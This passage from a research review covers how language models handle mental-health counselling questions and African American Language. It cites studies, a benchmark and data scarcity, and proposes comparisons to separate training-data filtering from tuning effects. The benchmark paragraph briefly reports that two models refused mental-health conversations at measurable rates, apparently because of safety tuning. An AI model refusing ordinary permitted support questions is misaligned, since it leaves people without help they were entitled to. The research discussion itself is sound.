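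In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), members of the public and licensed therapists both rated models' counselling replies above therapists' replies for clarity, encouragement and respectfulness. The questions and human replies came from a public website, so the study compared models with written advice, not with therapy. Tuning on conversations probably teaches these three qualities directly, so a model could learn them without reading many patients' accounts.

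*HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 610 mental-health conversations from a larger medical benchmark. The best models were statistically tied. Two models refused at measurable rates, more likely because of safety tuning than because of text missing from their training data.

Privacy explains the shortage of counselling sessions in training data better than filtering does. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) found only three public datasets of suitable counselling exchanges and attributed the shortage to privacy and consent rules. A filter can't remove sessions that never reached the web. Filtering is a more likely reason for missing text from support forums, since many of them are public.

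A warm, clear reply can still miss how serious a message is. The ratings for encouragement and the tie in overall scores don't show whether a model recognises a suicidal crisis, or understands someone who describes depression mainly as tiredness and pain. Dialect could make such mistakes more likely. All of Törnberg's models read AAL as angry more often than they did standard English, so a model might respond to a desperate message in AAL as if it were hostile. This inference rests on short constructed texts rather than on studies of people in distress.

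### Comparisons that would separate the causes

Researchers could test these explanations most directly on an open model whose developers publish the text from before and after each filter. For a particular judgment or treatment, they could calculate

mentions in training = mentions in the raw crawl × retention rate × average number of repeats

and then compare facts that differ in only one of these. The table lists a comparison for each rival explanation.

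| Rival explanation | Comparison | Result that would fit filtering |
|---|---|---|
| The text is scarce | Facts with equal mentions in the raw crawl but different retention rates | The model recalls the retained facts better |
| Paywalls or privacy rules block the crawler | Only courts and forums that anyone can read | The gap remains |
| Later tuning changed the behaviour | The same model before and after tuning | The gap exists before tuning |
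| The model looks things up | The same model with and without search | The gap appears or widens without search |

The first comparison is the most informative, but the pages a filter keeps may also explain a fact more clearly. To rule that out, researchers would have to retrain the model with the discarded pages restored and the total number of tokens unchanged. For mental health, they could restore public forum posts and test both models on messages that express the same distress in different dialects. Clinicians would judge how serious each message is.

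For AAL, researchers could train two models on otherwise identical data, adding transcripts of native speakers for one and removing parodies for the other. Repeating Hofmann and colleagues' verdict experiments on both would show whether missing speech or surviving stereotypes matter more. Outsiders can't run most of these comparisons on GPT-6 or Claude because they don't have the training text or the untuned models, but they can still test the models with and without search.
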